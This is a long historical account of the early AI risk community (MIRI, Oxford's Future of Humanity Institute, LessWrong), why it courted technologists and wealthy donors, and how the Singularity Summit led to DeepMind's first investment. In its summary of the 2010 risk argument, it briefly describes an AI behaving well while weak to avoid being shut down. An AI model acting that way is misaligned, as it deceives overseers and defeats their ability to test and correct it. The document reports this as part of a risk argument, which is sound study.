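# How the early AI risk community courted technologists and billionaires, and what followed

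## The early AI risk community and the AI research of its time

The early AI risk community was a loose group of people and organisations who warned, between about 2000 and 2015, that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Most of its early support came from technology founders, investors and readers of a few websites about how to reason well. Academic AI researchers mostly gave it little attention, and the general public hardly knew it existed. Some of the technologists it reached later funded the research field now called AI safety, and some started companies that build the most capable AI systems. People still disagree about whether the community was wise to court them, and some of the sharpest critics are its own members.

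### The organisations

The oldest organisation is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, then 20, started it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. Futurists used "singularity" to mean the point at which machines more intelligent than people would begin to change the world faster than anyone could foresee. Many of the institute's first followers came from mailing lists for transhumanists, people who hope to improve the human body and mind through technology.

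According to Timelines' online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. By the end of that year, Peter Thiel, the investor and co-founder of PayPal, had agreed to match up to $100,000 in donations. The institute held the first Singularity Summit, its annual conference, at Stanford University in May 2006. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013.

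The community's main foothold in a university was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it began with three salaried researchers besides the director, and that much of their work was on the ethics of human enhancement. Its members had talked about danger from AI for years, but AI became a main research topic only around 2011. Bostrom had been writing a book on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. According to the institute, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

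Contact between Oxford and California led to a group blog, Overcoming Bias, which the economist Robin Hanson and people at the Oxford institute began in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote for it at length about human reasoning, morality and AI. In February 2009 he used those posts to start LessWrong, a community blog whose regulars came to call themselves rationalists. The two circles overlapped. Hanson was a research associate at Oxford, and Yudkowsky spoke at the Oxford institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks and wrote two chapters of the accompanying book.

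Two more groups became involved late. The physicist Max Tegmark, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Around the same time, part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, took up AI risk. The movement's largest funder in this area was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Funding grew substantially. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI alone had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, nearly all of it after the community had chosen its first audience.

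### The argument

The Singularity Institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) sets out the basic case for AI risk in a few pages. It starts from a suggestion the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. Designing machines takes intelligence, so if people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design an even better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

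Yudkowsky and colleagues worry that such a machine would be indifferent to people. They dismiss the robot that resents its masters as science fiction. A system that pursues some goal will usually do better at it with more energy and raw material, which people also need to live. Unless the goal happens to include human welfare in the right way, the system has no reason to leave people enough. It might also behave well while it is weak, since its makers could otherwise shut it down, so good behaviour in early tests would prove little.

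The argument is weakest on how fast machines would improve, which matters because slow improvement would give people time to notice mistakes and correct them. The paper acknowledges that each improvement makes the next one easier to find, but that the easiest improvements are found first. It still predicts fast progress, for two reasons. First, if software is the bottleneck, then by the time somebody writes the right program there may be plenty of cheap hardware to run many fast copies of it. Second, humans are probably far below the limit of possible intelligence, since they are merely the first species clever enough to build a civilisation. Both reasons are plausible, but neither is based on measurement. Hanson, who shared many of the same interests, debated the question with Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. He expected progress to spread gradually across many projects,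 with no single machine getting far ahead of the rest of the world.

The authors were more modest about timing than their reputation suggests. They said nobody could rule out human-level AI arriving within a few decades, though they could not be confident that it would. They thought the stakes justified starting early.

Their remedy was "Friendly AI", an AI with benevolent motives that stay stable as it rewrites itself. They illustrated the idea with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill. In the same way, a machine that truly had good aims would protect those aims. Giving it good aims is the hard part, because human values are complicated in ways that people cannot see by introspection. Researchers now call this the alignment problem. They doubted that a global treaty to restrict AI would hold, since the benefits and the competitive advantage would tempt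 everyone to break it, but they did want work on international cooperation to avoid an arms race. This preference bears on the choice of audience, because designing Friendly AI takes a few very able people and someone to pay them, whereas a treaty needs the support of governments and the voters behind them.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky became a critic of fast progress only later. In December 1998 Bostrom told him on a mailing list that he saw no reason why a superintelligent being had to be moral, given that some very clever people are wicked. Bostrom wanted designers to build in strong moral drives and a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He replied that whatever values people wrote in would contain errors, which the machine might amplify into something worse than death. He thought it better to build an AI that looked for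 correct answers and to trust it with morality. He also opposed delay, comparing the Singularity to a gigantic truck that nobody could stop.

Of the two views in that reply, he kept the fear of badly specified values through to the 2010 paper but gave up the trust that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find the right values by itself.

Yudkowsky gave up this view in stages. In June 2001, his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described design features that would make an AI benevolent, but by his later account he still thought of this as a precaution. *My Naturalistic Awakening* traces the break to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, in which a physical effect with no mind behind it forced the future towards one particular outcome. He compared this effect with natural selection and human planning and saw all three as "optimization processes", which narrow the future to a small range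 of possibilities. The strength of such a process does not determine which range that is. When he went back to the AI he had proposed in 1997, he concluded that it would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dates this realisation to late 2002, though he admits that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. MIRI dates the whole turn to 2000 to 2003. Both accounts are recollections by those involved, and they describe a neater conversion than the documents of the time do. MIRI now describes its founding goal as accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but in 2000 it told the US tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so some concern for safety was there from the start.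 Open Philanthropy gives a still milder version in a grant write-up, in which the institute set out to help humanity prepare. The 1998 exchange makes the direction of the change clear enough, but the date remains unclear.

The institute's public presentation changed much more slowly than its founder's opinions. In 2007 its official purpose was still to develop a "safe, stable and self-modifying" general AI. The following year it gave a grant to help launch OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. OpenCog's leader, Ben Goertzel, was the institute's director of research until 2010. The Summit covered robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine as well as AI. For about a decade, people who came across the institute found it warning of extinction while presenting itself as part of a movement that looked forward to the Singularity.

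MIRI took its new name partly because of a business deal. Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school for would-be technology leaders, bought the Summit in December 2012, and MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to rename itself so that people would not confuse the two organisations. It also considered how researchers would see the new name. In MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013), the executive director reported from market research that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow. One reader in the LessWrong thread *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence* said more bluntly that "Singularity" had lost its meaning and gave newcomers all kinds of odd associations.

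The Singularity Institute changed its plans around the time it changed its name to MIRI. In the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its director, Luke Muehlhauser, judged that the community of supporters was now large enough to supply researchers, so more of the institute's money could go to research. Two months later, MIRI launched a website that reflected a shift from "movement-building" to technical work.

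### AI research before and after 2012

The scientists who launched AI as a field at Dartmouth College in 1956 badly underestimated its difficulty. By 2000 most researchers had settled for programs that did one thing well, such as playing chess or recognising speech. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, was disreputable in most computer science departments, where it reminded people of decades of broken promises. Few people used the term. Goertzel popularised it in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*.

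The few people who did work on AGI did little to help the community's standing. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes a scene where people earned respect by having code, or at least a startup that would write code once it was funded. Some had raised venture capital by promising returns within five years. Admitting to not yet knowing how to build an AGI safely lowered a person's status. This is a participant's jaundiced account, but it shows the institute's awkward position. Most academics rejected its premise, and many of those who accepted it wanted to get on with building AGI.

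Sandberg writes that AI practitioners also questioned whether there was any real science in safety research, and that the Oxford group began publishing at AI conferences partly in response. But Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook did mention Friendly AI and cite Yudkowsky in its third edition, published in December 2009.

Deep learning, which trains large layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts of data, was a minority interest until 2012. That year a network from the University of Toronto won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a few years the method had taken over much of the field. Before then nobody could point to a working system that looked like an early version of the danger, so the case for AI risk had to rest on abstract reasoning. In 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues had suspected that powerful AI would need new insight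 more than faster hardware. The later advances depended heavily on bigger computers and bigger datasets. They had listed both among the field's new advantages but had not expected them to matter so much.

There was hardly any public money for the subject. In Sandberg's experience, academic funders like a topic to have prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and the Oxford institute started with none of these. The European Union paid for some of its early work, but that work was on human enhancement. Staff sometimes took on less relevant research to pay the bills. By Sandberg's breakdown, 60% of the institute's income from 2005 to 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, which had begun with a gift from the computing consultant and author James Martin. Another 20% came from the insurer Amlin for work on financial risk, and 20% from private donors. These shares add up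 to 100% without the European grants, so the breakdown cannot be complete. Still, even the Oxford institute, the AI risk group best placed to live on research grants in those years, could not do so.

### Four possible audiences

The community could appeal to four groups of people.

- *Technologists* found, run, invest in or write software for technology companies. The programmers who read LessWrong belong here as much as the founders do.
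- *Wealthy donors* are individuals, and the foundations that spend their money, rich enough to keep an organisation or a whole field going.
- *Academic machine-learning researchers* study how computers learn from data, and publish in the field's journals and conferences. After 2012 companies hired many of them away from universities, which blurs the line with technologists.
- *The general public* is everyone else, together with the press and the politicians who depend on its attention and votes.

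Some technologists, including Thiel and Tallinn, were also donors, which makes it hard to trace causes. When a software founder read about AI risk and then gave money, the record seldom shows whether the community had been looking for an engineer or a patron. The community did know where its ideas were well received. In a letter to researchers, the Singularity Institute quoted the computing pioneer Jaron Lanier, who had written in 2010 that ideas of this kind had "tremendous currency in Silicon Valley". Not everyone aimed at the same people. Sandberg says the Oxford institute also tried to reach policymakers, the public and particular research fields.

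### Timeline, 2000–2026

- 2000: Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins found the Singularity Institute.
- 2002–2003: Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence would not be moral by default.
- 2005: The institute moves to the Bay Area; Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute.
- 2006: The Singularity Summit and the blog Overcoming Bias begin.
- 2009: Yudkowsky starts LessWrong.
- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind.
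- 2012: Deep learning takes off; Singularity University buys the Summit.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI and turns to technical research.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; the Future of Life Institute opens.
- 2015: Open Philanthropy makes its first AI safety grant; Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others found OpenAI.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
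- 2023: Heads of the leading AI companies sign a statement on extinction risk; MIRI turns to policy and the public.
- 2024: The Future of Humanity Institute closes.
- 2025: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- 2026: MIRI is campaigning to halt AI development until somebody solves alignment.

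## Why the community looked to technologists and donors

The decision to court technologists is older than the community's fear of AI. Yudkowsky (1999) first worked out whom to win over in *The Plan to Singularity*, when he wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible. He feared that a war fought with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, could kill everyone, and he thought a sufficiently powerful AI might prevent such a war if it came first. He set a deadline of 2010 for building the AI and would have preferred 2005.

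### The plan of 1999–2000

Yudkowsky wanted internet tycoons and programmers to hear the whole idea, and science-fiction fans and readers of *Wired* to hear a milder version. He mostly worried about how chief executives, politicians, television reporters, clergy and the middle class would react. The easiest path, he wrote, needed "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", programmers who believed in the project, and politicians who left it alone. He doubted that this would last, because it depended on nobody else hearing about the Singularity or believing in it. So he planned to look first for founders, funders, writers and very good programmers, through outlets such as the technology site Slashdot and science-fiction magazines. Then he would try to convert Silicon Valley as a whole. He would approach the general public last, when it became necessary or when the institute could withstand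 a public row.

He thought that private foundations might be the best source of funding at the start, but that they usually pay for particular projects, whereas a rich individual may let a charity spend the money where it is most useful. He did not count on small donations, since by his figures even charities that ask for them get about 80% of their money from a few large donors. He hoped the institute would eventually become a "Silicon Crusade", the favourite charity of every technology millionaire.

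He also saw a danger in this. In his "nightmare scenario", the AI is almost ready to run and the board consists of funders who liked the sound of the Singularity but never really understood it. They lose their nerve or start meddling with the design. His answer was to publish the code and the accounts, so that the engineers could leave and start again elsewhere. But this plan still depended on rich donors, because the engineers would have to persuade at least one other major funder to back them.

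Much of this was soon out of date. Yudkowsky had assumed that no single project could afford to build a mind, and it would take an open-source effort with an industry around it. Once the Singularity Institute existed, he added a note saying that a private research team might manage it. By about 2003 he had also given up hope that a superintelligence would be good by default. The interest in Silicon Valley seems to have survived both changes, since the institute moved to the Bay Area in 2005.

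### The strategic plan of 2011

By August 2011 the Singularity Institute's purpose was to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society, and it had many more audiences in mind. In the *Strategic Plan* (2011), its president, Michael Vassar, described the institute as a networking centre for scientists, entrepreneurs and investors. The Summit drew about 1,000 people and was beginning to make a profit. LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month, and the institute called the rationalists "a critical source of funding and talent".

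It also planned to find researchers by visiting universities, getting to know professors who taught relevant subjects, and going to mathematics and programming contests. It wanted to publish more research, partly to become more credible to donors and possible collaborators. It hoped to get on to National Public Radio and the technology site Gizmodo, apply for grants, and find new sources of money. With an extra $500,000 a year, it would hire two researchers, run a summer programme for mathematics-olympiad students, and invite tenured professors to spend their sabbaticals there.

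Some supporters found the mixture confusing. When the Singularity Institute (2011) posted the plan on LessWrong, one reader asked why it meant to hand its rationality training to another organisation but keep the Summit. Muehlhauser, then a staff member and soon to be director, answered that the institute might hand over the Summit too at some point, but that the training had priority. Another reader had been put off by the institute's interviews with the charity evaluator GiveWell, but liked the plan's promises of transparency and outreach enough to donate $500.

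Four reasons for focusing on technologists and donors recur in the plans and the surrounding arguments. Some are better than others, and they did not all apply at the same time.

### A small team might do it alone

If a handful of exceptional people could build a safe AI, the institute only had to find and pay them. In January 2010 Yudkowsky said that saving the species would come down, metaphorically, to "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement". Academic papers mattered because they attracted money and talent for that group. He thought most sympathisers should do whatever they were best at and donate part of their earnings. He also wanted the group to be small for safety, because a single defector could use the same knowledge to throw together a simpler AI that destroyed the world.

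Yudkowsky had not changed his mind by October 2013, when he and Muehlhauser met three friendly sceptics. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) is the transcript. He thought civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, asked whether MIRI was engaging the right community. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted people who would do the research more than people who would influence somebody else. He had never had much hope of making a careless AGI project's system safe by handing over research results decades later. He thought concern for safety had to shape the work from the beginning.

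Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, said that building safety in from the start takes the least technical work but much more outreach. This was a serious problem for the small-team plan. If safety has to be there from the start and somebody else builds the machine, then somebody has to persuade the builders, and a few mathematicians in Berkeley were badly placed to do that. The plan made sense only if MIRI, or a project that already shared its worries, finished first. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, doubted that safety had to be built into every component, and gave the example of a vision system that Google might build within 10 or 20 years. If he was right, ordinary machine-learning researchers were making parts that a safe AI could use, which was a reason to talk to them.

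Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, goes further in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), arguing that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time. He says a small team could never be confident enough that it had found every hidden flaw to justify switching the machine on. If it succeeded, a few people would hold power over a world that had not agreed to it. Dai had told the institute in 2004 that it might do more good by publicising the danger and looking into ways of raising human intelligence. One reply to his post was that everybody already knew the plan was bad, and that its defenders thought the alternatives were worse. This is a fair answer to the complaint about risk, but a weaker defence of the choice of audience, because telling more people was one of the alternatives.

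The small-team idea explains why the institute thought it could do without mass support, but not why Yudkowsky first turned to Silicon Valley. He did that when he still thought the job would take an industry.

### Universities would not fund or reward the work

In 1999 Yudkowsky wrote off academic AI as a field crippled by ideas from the 1950s, though universities had not turned him down. He expected to find talent among cognitive scientists and programmers. He thought AI departments might have a few geniuses, but was not sure that telling them about the project was "worth the controversy". In his essay *Competent Elites* (2008), he described once going to a mainstream AI conference. He looked at the posters, talked to researchers over lunch and left before the end, having decided that they were far below the field's big names. So for much of the decade, his low opinion of academic AI was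 based on reading and little contact with its researchers.

Better evidence came later. In explaining its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) noted that universities often gave little attention to research on how to handle AI risk. Such work crosses disciplines, is speculative, and depends on assumptions that other researchers may not share. A clearly stated mathematical problem has none of these problems, since a mathematician can enjoy working on it without caring about AI. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. But this was only a comment, and mathematicians were not building AI. Steinhardt also doubted that they had the best skills for the problem.

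Vassar had some success with academics. According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), he built relationships with the psychologist Gary Marcus, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher David Chalmers, whose two papers brought the Singularity to the attention of mainstream philosophers. None of them was a machine-learning researcher at the time. The institute also had more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all its earlier years together, though some had not yet been published. So academics would engage with the subject when approached suitably. The claim about money is stronger, since even the Oxford institute struggled to support itself on research grants.

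### Technologists already believed in large technical change

Yudkowsky ranked audiences by "shock level", meaning how advanced a technology they could contemplate without alarm. He guessed that at least 1,000 people had to read an article to produce one useful supporter, and that an audience already comfortable with nanotechnology or AI might produce ten times as many. He based these numbers on his experience with a website and meant them only as orders of magnitude, but they gave an organisation with almost no money a good practical reason to start with technologists.

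Yudkowsky also admired them, most openly in *Competent Elites*. He had grown up expecting venture capitalists to be "fools in business suits". Then he met Steve Jurvetson, who critiqued an analogy between immune systems and nanotechnology more thoroughly than Yudkowsky had been about to. At a private gathering where about half the guests were chief executives, he found people who understood difficult subjects faster than others, made fewer mistakes and were more willing to accept suggestions. They also seemed "happier and more alive". He placed the few members of Congress he had met one level lower, with partners at lesser-known venture capital firms.

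He warned several times that his sample was extremely biased, because he met business leaders only at events run by people who would invite him. One reader objected that a chief executive's job is largely to inspire people and seem clever, so seeming clever proves little. Another wanted a measure of achievement other than how much people sparkled in conversation. A third thought that intelligent people often go wrong because they are too fond of their own theories, which is a problem for an essay about whom to trust with large decisions.

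Yudkowsky's essay suggests that he found the company of rich people more rewarding than that of ordinary AI researchers, and that he thought he had good reason to. He does not lay out a fundraising plan or advise anyone to court the rich. He also does not discuss whether quick and confident people would be good judges of AI risk.

The institute later decided that an interest in technology was a poor test of a supporter. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser recalls that Yudkowsky's early appeals had selected people for "interest in future technology" when he needed people "able to reason well". Technologists were easy to reach and their belief in progress made them receptive, but it did not help them follow the argument about danger. When Yudkowsky explained why an intelligent machine need not be good, their replies were like free association. To attract people who wanted to think better,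 he then wrote the blog posts now known as the Sequences, which led to LessWrong, and a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

### Publicity might do harm

Yudkowsky originally opposed publicity because he feared that the public would turn against AI and that governments would regulate it. His argument, made in 1999, did not involve a race. He was prepared to fight regulations or evade them, if necessary by moving the project to Australia or China. He accepted that introductory articles could leave out the most startling parts, but insisted that writers must not state anything they did not believe. These positions made sense if the aim was to build AI quickly. Once he had concluded that AI could kill everyone, public alarm and regulation might have been useful, so avoiding them needed a new justification.

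By 2010 he expected that if Friendly AI became a fashionable cause worth billions, most of the money would pay for bad work by prestigious people, who would drown out the few with something sensible to say. He also thought that if the knowledge of how to build powerful AI became widespread, somebody would use it carelessly. But Muehlhauser, of the institute, told LessWrong readers in 2011 that a lot of research on Friendly AI could be done in the open. Some supporters also worried about ridicule. In the same discussion, one feared that the Singularity, which many atheists and sceptics considered a fringe belief, would hurt the reputation of rationality training.

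The fear of a race is the hardest of these to reconcile with what the institute did. Anybody worried about a race had more reason to be careful with software founders and investors than with the public, because founders and investors could at least try to build an AI. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argues that MIRI's plan predictably inspired DeepMind and OpenAI to join in, and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get a hearing. A commenter doubted that anybody founded a company to beat MIRI, but thought it quite plausible that the talks and introductions that went with the plan had brought superintelligence closer by spreading the idea. He also credited this publicity with helping to create the field of alignment.

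### Selling the Summit and cutting outreach

The change of 2012–2013 looks more like a response to an offer than the end of a long plan. Singularity University approached the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) about the Summit in late 2011. In mid-2012 the institute decided to negotiate and, provisionally, to do less outreach. According to MIRI, it would have kept running the Summit if the sale had fallen through. Singularity University also got the institute's name and web address, and Singularity University (2012) announced that it would widen the conference to include energy, medicine, design and entrepreneurship. The institute put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. It had just held a week-long workshop in which four people worked on a single mathematical problem, and they judged the result equivalent to one to three published papers.

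In early 2013, after taking advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI decided to focus on mathematical research and do much less public outreach. It said that it was unclear whether more outreach would achieve much, and that the Oxford institute and a new centre for existential risk at Cambridge were already doing it, with prestige that MIRI could not match. Neither reason implies that the public was the wrong audience. Mathematical research was also relatively inexpensive, as a small workshop cost only about $5,000. Muehlhauser also hoped that technical problems would attract exceptionally able people, who might then start to think about strategy.

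In 2013 MIRI's staff still gave talks about controlling superintelligence, speaking to roughly 145 people at Stanford, Oxford, Facebook and two smaller technology companies, and to about 50 at a conference for effective altruists. Only the effective altruists are known to have donated as a result. Muehlhauser concluded that most audiences had too much to take in at once, and that introducing them to related ideas first, such as effective altruism or the study of reasoning, worked better. He called this indirect outreach. MIRI gave away more than 2,500 paperbacks of the opening chapters of Yudkowsky's novel. When Muehlhauser asked new donors and researchers how they had first come across MIRI or its circle, they named the novel most often, followed by the Sequences.

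So for 2014 MIRI planned still fewer direct appeals, more chapters of the novel and an electronic edition of the Sequences. The evidence for this plan was thin, because Muehlhauser had asked only people who had already become useful, and their answers could not show whom the same effort might have won over elsewhere. A novel that had been online for years also had an advantage over a handful of talks given a few months earlier. Muehlhauser acknowledged that MIRI was still collecting data and might have to revise its conclusions.

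### Was there one strategy?

The community came close to having a policy of seeking money from rich technologists. Yudkowsky wanted them as patrons before the institute that became MIRI existed, and the institute was still cultivating them in 2011. Outside fundraising, the evidence that the community favoured insiders over the public is mixed. MIRI called public outreach a past "major focus", mainly because of the Summit, which sought and got coverage in *Time*, *Forbes* and *The New York Times*. The conference reached a fairly narrow public of thousands of people over several years, but the effort to attract reporters suggests that the institute was not trying to speak only to insiders.

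People who knew MIRI well disagree about what it was trying to do. In the replies to *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, one commenter who had spent about a decade among its researchers recalled that they wanted to make technical progress, create a public field of study, and help important decision-makers think more clearly. Others pointed to papers from 2001, and to a video posted by 2011 in which Yudkowsky describes his job as first working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one. The first commenter conceded that people at the time had argued seriously for building it. The accounts are compatible, since MIRI could hope to build a Friendly AI itself and still want allies in case it failed.

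Much of the eventual audience found the community on its own. By 1999 Yudkowsky had given up the idea of contacting well-known technologists directly, because most of them did not want to be approached. He planned to publish and wait for the interested ones to get in touch. He thought early money would most likely come from foundations, but the institute's first backers, the Atkinses, were internet entrepreneurs. A Harry Potter novel later became the most common way into the community, which nobody had planned in 2000. The largest local group outside the Bay Area developed in New York, where Vassar had begun bringing people together in 2006. Several early members of that group, including Carl Shulman, later joined the institute's staff.

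## The Singularity Summit and the first investment in DeepMind

The Singularity Summit brought the early AI risk community together with scientists, company founders and investors. In 2010, two of DeepMind's founders came to the Summit looking for funding. DeepMind was then little more than a plan to build AGI in London. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, whose venture capital firm, Founders Fund, became their first backer. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and the laboratory now builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world. Wei Dai argues that the community helped start the race to build AGI. If it did, its role is easiest to trace in Yudkowsky's introduction and the investment that followed.

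### How the conference worked

The Singularity Institute founded the Summit in 2006 with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before. Tyler Emerson was then the institute's executive director, according to Timelines. Each year, about 25 speakers appeared over two days. The first three Summits were in the Bay Area, and later ones alternated between there and New York.

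Entry was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge for registration and take sponsors. A LessWrong reader who was thinking of donating reviewed the institute's tax filings and published the results as *SIAI* (2011). He had expected the conference to lose money. The 2007 Summit cost about $101,600. Costs rose every year, but fees and sponsorship kept pace, and the conference made a surplus in 2010. The institute's staff told GiveWell (2011) that it was "(slightly) revenue-positive". The institute paid its chief operating officer about $50,000 a year and could not have subsidised a large event for long. In the same conversation, the staff listed "evangelism" among their activities, meaning getting people interested and preparing the ground for a Friendly AI team.

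The attendance figures come from the organisers. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* gives a regular attendance of over 800, while the Singularity Institute advertised about 1,000 in December 2012. Recordings reached hundreds of thousands more people online, according to *SIAI*. *Popular Science*, *Popular Mechanics*, the *Guardian*, *Scientific American* and *Wired* also covered the Summit.

| Year | Place | Some of the speakers |
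|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | Kurzweil; Bostrom; cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter; environmentalist Bill McKibben |
| 2007 | San Francisco | Peter Norvig of Google; roboticist Rodney Brooks; venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson |
| 2008 | San Jose | Intel's technology chief Justin Rattner; roboticist Cynthia Breazeal; science journalist John Horgan |
| 2009 | New York | Thiel; philosopher David Chalmers; AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber |
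| 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg; neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski; magician and sceptic James Randi |
| 2011 | New York | Jaan Tallinn; Max Tegmark; software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram; quiz champion Ken Jennings |
| 2012 | San Francisco | Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker; AI researcher Melanie Mitchell |

Danger from AI took up a small part of the programme. Bostrom spoke about AI and existential risk at the first Summit, and Yudkowsky presented open problems in Friendly AI in 2011. But of the 21 sessions that MIRI lists for 2010, only one has Friendly AI in its title, a talk by David Hanson, who makes humanlike robots. Other sessions that year covered mice that regrow tissue, the future of energy, and whether scientific consensus exists.

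The summits catered at least as much to people who wanted to build AGI as to people who feared it. In 2007 Goertzel gave a talk called "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try", and the entrepreneur Barney Pell discussed how to design, develop and fund a general AI. In 2009 Thiel sat on a panel about venture capital. The 2012 programme had a session for Thiel Fellows, young people Thiel paid to work on their own projects instead of going to university. One of them was Christopher Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic.

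The speakers also included several respected academic researchers, such as Sejnowski, Schmidhuber and Mitchell, so the community was not avoiding academics. But giving one talk at a varied conference does not make someone a supporter, and many of the speakers were there to disagree. Brooks, for example, called his talk "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event".

*SIAI*, written in 2011, acknowledges that a conference is hard to evaluate because most of its benefits come later and elsewhere. It suggests that people gained at least as much from meeting each other as from the talks. It also expresses the hope that press coverage would make the subject less shocking, so that experts who feared ridicule would feel free to work on it. It does not mention the most consequential meeting in the Summit's history, which had already taken place.

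The institute sold the Summit in December 2012 to Singularity University, whose chancellor, Kurzweil, had co-founded both the university and the Summit. Singularity University did not announce the price, but said that the institute would help produce some later Summits. Muehlhauser said that the money would help the institute hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

### Legg and Hassabis at the 2010 Summit

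Shane Legg had known people in the community for about a decade. Around 2000 he worked for Goertzel's software company. He then took a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, and the two worked out a formal measure of intelligence. It scores an agent by the reward it can expect to earn across every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. The measure doesn't specify what the reward is for, so a machine could score very highly and still have terrible aims. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion by another route. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), describes Yudkowsky as an inspiration to one of DeepMind's founders, evidently Legg.

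Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London, where both were researching neuroscience. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a designer of computer games, and had wanted to build powerful AI since he was 17. His biographer, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, writes in *The Infinity Machine* (2026) that he "was never part of the Singularity crowd", but his idea of how to build AI safely was a lot like Yudkowsky's. He imagined a small group of elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working on nothing else until they had a safe superintelligence. Mallaby, in a passage quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, compares this to the Manhattan Project and to the space station in *Ender's Game*, a science-fiction novel Hassabis loved. Hassabis probably did not need the community for his ambition or his plan, but he did need money.

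Hassabis and Legg went to America to look for investment, and Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit. Hassabis spoke on "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". Legg spoke on universal measures of intelligence and joined Yudkowsky, Goertzel and the psychologist John Tooby for a panel on narrow and general intelligence. According to the newsletter *Millicosm*'s review of Mallaby's biography, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced the pair to Thiel.

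Thiel had spoken at the Summits of 2006, 2007 and 2009, but MIRI does not list him as a speaker for 2010, so the introduction probably mattered more than the programme. Legg already knew Yudkowsky and could have asked him for an introduction by email. DeepMind might well have reached Thiel without the Summit, provided the institute had still won him over. Two neuroscientists from London seem less likely to have reached him if the institute had spent those years courting professors instead.

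### Thiel or Nosek?

Founders Fund invested $2 million in DeepMind at a valuation of $4 million, which bought it half the company. Hagey and Mallaby both credit Yudkowsky with the introduction, but they differ over why the firm agreed to invest.

In Hagey's account, the key relationship was between Thiel and Yudkowsky, who deeply influenced Thiel's early AI investments. Mallaby gives the main role to Luke Nosek, an early member of the PayPal team and one of the first partners at Founders Fund. Nosek had persuaded the firm to invest heavily in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and by 2010 he was looking for the next Musk. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in 2026 that Nosek "falls in love with Demis", while Thiel was interested but kept his distance. Thiel and the other partners were reluctant to invest in a company based in London, but Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings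 and got the deal through.

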